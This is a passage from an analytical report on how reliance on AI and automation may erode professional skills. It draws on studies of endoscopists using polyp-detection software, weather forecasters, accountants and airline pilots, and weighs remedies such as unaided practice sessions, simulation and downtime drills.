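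Two other studies suggest that the learner's own effort is the important factor. In the logic-puzzle experiment from *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), improvement on unaided puzzles depended less on how often people asked for help than on whether they kept reasoning for themselves. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Practice habits that the researchers associate with AI use were accompanied by slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to the teams of two elite contests. The study is observational, and elite programmers differ from others in many ways.

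The Kraków result does not fit a simple contrast between answers and explanations. A green box is an answer without an explanation, yet the endoscopists who trained with boxes later found more adenomas. One possible reason is that the trainee still has to steer the camera, inspect the spot and decide whether it is a polyp or a bubble. But the box takes over the search, so one would expect these trainees to be worse at spotting flat lesions without it, and they found more of those too. Either the alerts taught the three doctors where to look, or they were good at finding lesions regardless.

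A trainee can read an AI's explanation as passively as a one-word diagnosis, so an explanation does not guarantee effort either. It is more useful for a teaching hospital to ask whether the trainee still performs the step she is supposed to be learning. A resident learning to diagnose could commit to a diagnosis before the AI comments on it. A resident who has already mastered diagnosis and is learning to manage treatment might lose little by seeing the AI's diagnosis first.

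### What medical educators recommend

Educators disagree about when trainees should start using AI. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) argue that trainees should perhaps not have access to AI in clinical care until they have basic competence. Pedersen and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite from their Norwegian trial. They recommend giving CADe to trainees and early-career endoscopists first, because they gain the most from it.

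Ong is concerned with the doctor's later ability, and Pedersen mainly with polyps that a trainee would miss today without the software. The two recommendations may be compatible, because everyone in the Norwegian trial had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began. A hospital could require a certain number of unaided procedures before switching the software on, though no study has established what that number should be.

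In *AI made me a better doctor* (The Straits Times, 2026), the physician Rachael Bedard gives a reason for treating experienced doctors and trainees differently. She uses AI all the time and feels confident that she has mastered what doctors do, but less confident about medicine's ever-changing facts. An experienced doctor can use AI to fill gaps in her knowledge and judge the answer by what she already knows. A student may not yet have the judgement to do this. However, Bedard's worry about her own students is an impression, and teachers could easily mistake new habits for lost ability.

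*From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* is more optimistic, arguing that medical AI currently assists doctors more than it replaces their work, though it accepts that overreliance may be especially harmful early in a career. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares AI to calculators, which people once feared would ruin pupils' mathematics. Schools adapted by protecting the core skills and emphasising higher-order reasoning. The editorial also says the comparison may fail because AI increasingly takes over judgement and interpretation, the skills that teachers would want to emphasise instead.

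*AI In Dental Education* holds training programmes responsible. If a school lets students advance on work they could do only with AI, its curriculum and examinations are at fault. This seems right, because a student cannot easily tell what she has failed to learn. Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, reports that teachers may need to change their assignments for similar reasons.

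Delaying access may be difficult, because many trainees have already used these tools. About 38% of the Chinese students in He's experiment already had some experience with AI diagnosis. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the second pilot after clearer warnings. Those were paid online workers, but a resident at the end of a night shift has at least as much reason to use AI.

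Usage figures also can't show whether trainees are learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) discusses data from over four million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, in which people worked with the AI in about 57% of use and handed tasks over to it in 43%. Such records mainly show how people apply skills they already have. A resident who wants a second opinion after thinking hard may type the same question as one who has no idea.

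### Trainee forecasters

There appears to be no comparable study of trainee weather forecasters using either the older guidance or learned models. In the 1970s Sawyer doubted how well newer forecasters understood the atmosphere, but that was a personal impression. In the later interviews and workshops, researchers asked forecasters about their trust in models but did not test beginners without them.

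A weather service could run such a study more easily than a hospital. Each day, half of its recruits could write a forecast from observations and charts before seeing any guidance, while the other half started from the guidance. After a year, both groups would forecast the same days without guidance, and their forecasts could be checked against the actual weather almost immediately. Even if the recruits who had started from guidance did just as well, the result should only modestly reassure hospitals, because trainee doctors get much less feedback than trainee forecasters.

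## Which skills should be kept, and what keeps them?

Practising a skill takes time that a doctor or forecaster could spend on something else, so some old skills are not worth keeping. The surgeon Nabil Chehade, whom Tanner quotes, once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He says that 15 or 20 years later they don't need to, because the technology can now handle many of those complications without open surgery.

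Chehade is speaking from memory and gives no complication rates, and his word "many" implies that some patients still need the older operation. Surgeons also usually notice when keyhole surgery goes wrong, whereas a growth that both a polyp detector and the doctor miss causes no immediate trouble. Letting a skill go is safest when people can see the new method's failures and deal with them using that same method.

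The physicians Parsons and Rodman focus on responsibilities instead. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but argue that doctors must still weigh each patient's circumstances, accept risk and answer for the outcome. Their argument doesn't settle which skills doctors need, because a doctor who can't tell a good diagnosis from a bad one can take responsibility for the treatment but can do little to make sure it is right.

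### Four reasons to keep a skill

The most obvious reason to keep a skill is that systems break down. This matters more when the work can't wait. If a polyp detector fails, a hospital can postpone some colonoscopies, but a hurricane forecast is due every six hours while the storm is active.

People also need skills for cases outside a system's range. In the 2022 heat study, about half of the record temperatures at weather stations were hotter than any forecast in the learned ensembles. A forecaster who could only read the models' output would have had no basis for predicting anything hotter.

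Professionals also need some skill to notice a system's errors. The radiologists who caught the fracture software's mistakes in children with brittle bones needed to be able to read an X-ray themselves. *Deskilling dilemma* extends the concern to "moral deskilling", in which doctors become less able to recognise when a system's advice conflicts with a patient's interests or values. For example, a doctor might stop asking whether a patient fears bleeding more than a clot.

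Finally, experts have to supply the judgements used to train and test the next system. People drew the annotations that trained the polyp detector EndoMind, and specialists at the US National Hurricane Center reconstruct the storm tracks used to score forecasts. If those specialists could only copy a model's reconstruction, the center would be scoring models' forecasts against a model's output.

These reasons do not require everyone to keep the same skills. Only a few experts need to be able to label images or reconstruct storms, but everyone who approves a system's output must be able to spot its errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an editorial from the World Federation for Ultrasound in Medicine and Biology that calls for every operator to be able to work safely when the tool is unavailable, out of scope or wrong.

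### When does a loss of skill outweigh the benefit?

Suppose polyp-detection software (CADe) raises endoscopists' adenoma detection rate (ADR) by $g$ points in procedures that use it. Suppose it also lowers the same doctors' ADR by $l$ points in procedures that don't. If they use it in a share $s$ of procedures, their average ADR changes by

$$sg-(1-s)\,l, \quad\text{which is positive only if}\quad s>\frac{l}{g+l}.$$

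The Polish colonoscopy study reported a 6.0-point loss in ADR, and the randomised trials cited by Budzyń and colleagues found an average gain of 8.1 points. With these figures, CADe raises average ADR only if doctors use it in more than $6.0/14.1$, or about 43%, of procedures. A clinic that used it in a third of procedures would lower its average ADR by 1.3 points, while one that used it in half would gain about one point.

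The threshold changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Gain with CADe | Loss without it | Share of use needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial average and Polish loss | 8.1 | 6.0 | 43% |
| Smallest loss in the Polish confidence interval | 8.1 | 1.6 | 16% |
| Largest loss in that interval | 8.1 | 10.5 | 56% |
| Trials overstate the gain by a factor of two | 4.05 | 6.0 | 60% |
| Doctors in the trials had already lost six points | 2.1 | 6.0 | 74% |
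| No real loss | 8.1 | 0 | Any use pays |

The fifth row reflects the concern that doctors in the trials had already become worse at working unaided. If their unaided rate had fallen by 6.0 points, a gain of 8.1 points would put them only 2.1 points above the original rate.

The Polish centres used CADe in 53% of procedures, above the 43% threshold, yet their overall ADR fell by 4.5 points. This is because the threshold assumes that ADR with the software on is 8.1 points higher than before its introduction, whereas at these centres it was 3.1 points lower. If the software caused that 3.1-point drop, no amount of use would raise overall ADR above its earlier level. But other changes that winter may have lowered both figures, so the Polish results are a poor basis for estimating $g$.

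The calculation gives every point of ADR the same value, although many of the extra adenomas that CADe finds are very small. It also treats the gain $g$ as fixed, but $g$ may shrink over time because an endoscopist whose own search gets worse will miss more of the growths that the software misses.

If a hospital uses CADe in 99% of procedures, a six-point loss in the other 1% lowers its average ADR by only 0.06 points. Such a hospital has little reason to preserve doctors' skill at unaided search just for outages. It has a better reason if the same skill helps them find what the software misses while it is running.

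### The accountants who had forgotten

When a system is always on, a loss of skill can stay hidden for years because researchers can't compare days with and without the software, as they can in colonoscopy. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem at an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. From 2008, a specialised program calculated how much value clients' buildings, machines and other assets lost each year, and produced the tax reports. The accountants remained legally responsible for the reports but largely stopped checking them. When the tax office asked questions, one accountant pasted in the answers the program suggested.

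In 2015 the firm switched to a general accounting system without these functions. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about balance sheets that didn't match. The accountants had not recorded the differences between depreciation in the accounts and depreciation for tax, because the old program had recorded them automatically and some accountants did not know this was necessary. The firm had to hire consultants from the old program's maker to correct the reports.

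The firm had taken precautions. The program could display explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at them. One accountant was responsible for keeping the others' knowledge up to date, but left soon after managers decided to drop the program. Other staff could attend outside training but did not have to, and nobody tested their skills. One recalled tuning out during the internal sessions.

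The accountants recovered by studying tax law and old manuals, working out the program's logic from its past reports, and attending workshops and compulsory training. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the case, reports that one of the accountants had never done the work by hand, so not all of this improvement was recovery. It also reports that the firm had used the program for over a decade, which matches Lenharo's figure, but the 2023 paper gives seven years.

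The 2023 paper draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss themselves. The researchers did not test anyone's skills before or after the change, and some of the difficulty came from the extra work the new system created. But the missing entries in clients' accounts are stronger evidence than people's memories of what they used to know.

A hospital could face the same problem if it changed suppliers. An outage may end within hours, but a new contract can remove a function for years, and managers may not know how much their staff depended on it.

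### Manual flying by airline pilots

Aviation has more experience than medicine in trying to preserve skills that automation has largely taken over. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an alert to airlines because flight data showed "an increase in manual handling errors", according to AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*. The FAA said airline policies should ensure that all pilots had opportunities to practise manual flying. Its European counterpart, EASA (2013), recommended but did not require manual flying in regular simulator training and, when appropriate, on real flights.

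The FAA alert *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) advises airlines to teach and assess manual flying, and to encourage pilots to do it when conditions permit, at least periodically for a whole departure or arrival. The captain decides when it is safe, based on weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. The alert advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The FAA had already added exercises to airlines' required training, including recovering from a stall and flying without a reliable airspeed reading.

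The kind of practice matters as well as the amount. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Eleven said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off, but only two also turned off the flight director, which shows a pilot what control movements to make. None practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer. The pilots' control of the aircraft was mostly good even without recent practice. But when navigating without the computer, they missed five of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of nearly 4,700 feet.

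This matches a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, in which pilots trained to a good standard and then did not fly for four months. They kept most of their hand-eye skills but became much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising problems. Diagnosis depends heavily on these cognitive skills, so doctors probably need to practise thinking through cases without AI as well as performing the physical parts of procedures.

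Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about as they flew. They were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The pilots' performance on the mental tasks was associated with how much their minds wandered while they used automation. Paying attention to what a system is doing may therefore help preserve the skill it has taken over, though 16 pilots are too few to establish that.

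It is unclear whether the official advice worked. Aviation Today's *FAA to Consider New Airline Pilot Training Requirements* (2016) describes a government audit that interviewed managers at nine airlines and reported the FAA's estimate that pilots used automation for 90% of flight time. The FAA had not established whether its 2013 alert had led to more manual flying. In 2020, the FAA sought approval for a survey of how airlines had responded to the 2017 advice, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities*. The survey could show whether airlines had changed their policies, but not whether pilots had kept their skills.

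### What might protect doctors and forecasters?

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian colonoscopy studies, told Lenharo in 2026 that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". Researchers are still trying to find out whether the Polish decline was real, so they have had little opportunity to test solutions, and the evidence for the main proposals is mostly indirect.

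| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions without the tool | Patients go without its help | Indirect: Polish doctors alternated and still did worse |
| Own judgement before seeing the output | Time on every case | Tests against wrong advice, not against deskilling |
| Simulation | Staff time and equipment | Routine in aviation; proposed against deskilling from AI |
| Individual feedback | Collecting outcomes | Better forecasts with guidance; unaided skill unknown |
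| Downtime drills | Disruption and delay | Proposed only |
| Monitoring unaided performance | Many unaided cases | Proposed only; can reveal a loss but not prevent it |

Sessions without the tool give the most direct practice, but they put patients at a disadvantage. If CADe really adds 8.1 points of ADR, doctors who do 100 colonoscopies without it will find adenomas in about eight fewer patients. Even if those sessions completely prevented a six-point loss in unaided ADR, it would take about 135 other unaided procedures to make up for this. The sessions may also fail to preserve skill. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without the software, so if they did lose skill, alternating days did not prevent it. Longer periods without the software might, but no study has compared the two schedules.

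Recording a judgement before seeing the system's output gives a doctor practice without depriving the patient of the system's help. For a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year, spending an extra 20 seconds on each adds about 28 hours. This is less practical in colonoscopy, where the software's boxes appear on live video, although an endoscopist could search one section of the colon unaided and then inspect it again with the software on. The experiments in which doctors answered first had mixed results on whether they accepted wrong advice, and none tested whether the habit preserves skill over months. Doctors may also put less effort into a first answer if they know help is coming, as the people searching artificial mammograms did.

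Simulation doesn't put patients at risk, and it can include rare failures. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the cockpit's warning system and introduced instrument faults to see whether pilots would notice. A hospital could similarly show endoscopists videos of subtle polyps without the AI's boxes, and a forecast office could replay an old storm with the guidance hidden. But simulation probably protects only the skills that people practise in it. Airline pilots already train in simulators, but those in Casner's study still had trouble navigating without the computer.

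Individual feedback shows a professional when her own judgement improves on the system's. Forecasts improved under the MAN/MOS programme, but the forecasters could still see the guidance. To measure a doctor's own skill, a hospital would have to record her answer before she saw the system's. Confidence signals, such as the traffic lights in the Lahore trial, may help doctors resist wrong advice, but they don't give doctors practice at working without a system.

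In a downtime drill, staff work for a while as though the system had failed. Eric Poon, who oversees health information at Duke Health, told a conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". Regular drills might reduce that discomfort and show which tasks people can no longer do. To limit the risk, a hospital could keep the system running but hide its output from staff, while a supervisor compares that output with their decisions. The comparison is essential because some errors take a long time to surface. The accountants worked for months without their old program before anyone noticed the missing entries, so a drill that tested only whether work continued would not have revealed the problem.

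Monitoring unaided performance is difficult for individual doctors because chance affects their results so much. If an endoscopist's true ADR is 28.4%, the 95% margin of error over 100 colonoscopies is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.284\times0.716}{100}}\approx 0.09,$$

or about nine points either way. A six-point fall would be hard to distinguish from luck. A hospital could combine results from several doctors, or give everyone the same set of test videos at regular intervals. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest looking for warning signs instead, such as whether staff understand what the system is doing, keep their knowledge up to date and check its output. Managers can collect this information more cheaply, but nobody has shown how well it predicts actual skill.

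### Practice in 2026

Weather services were keeping forecasters in practice mostly by leaving them part of the work, such as writing the official hurricane forecasts in the US and adjusting forecast details in Britain. The Met Office's data science courses may help staff judge machine-learning models, but they give no practice at forecasting without one.

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals were introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that staff at Banner Health, a US hospital group, scrutinised every AI tool before trainees could use it. This could keep unsuitable tools away from trainees, but the hospital would still have to test trainees without AI to find out whether they were learning with the approved tools.

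Doctors seem willing to accept such measures. In *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of lung specialists in ten countries, respondents broadly supported steps to prevent deskilling, though the survey measured opinions rather than skill. Most respondents worked where AI was still rare or new, so their hospitals can still measure unaided performance before AI becomes routine and use it as a baseline for later tests.
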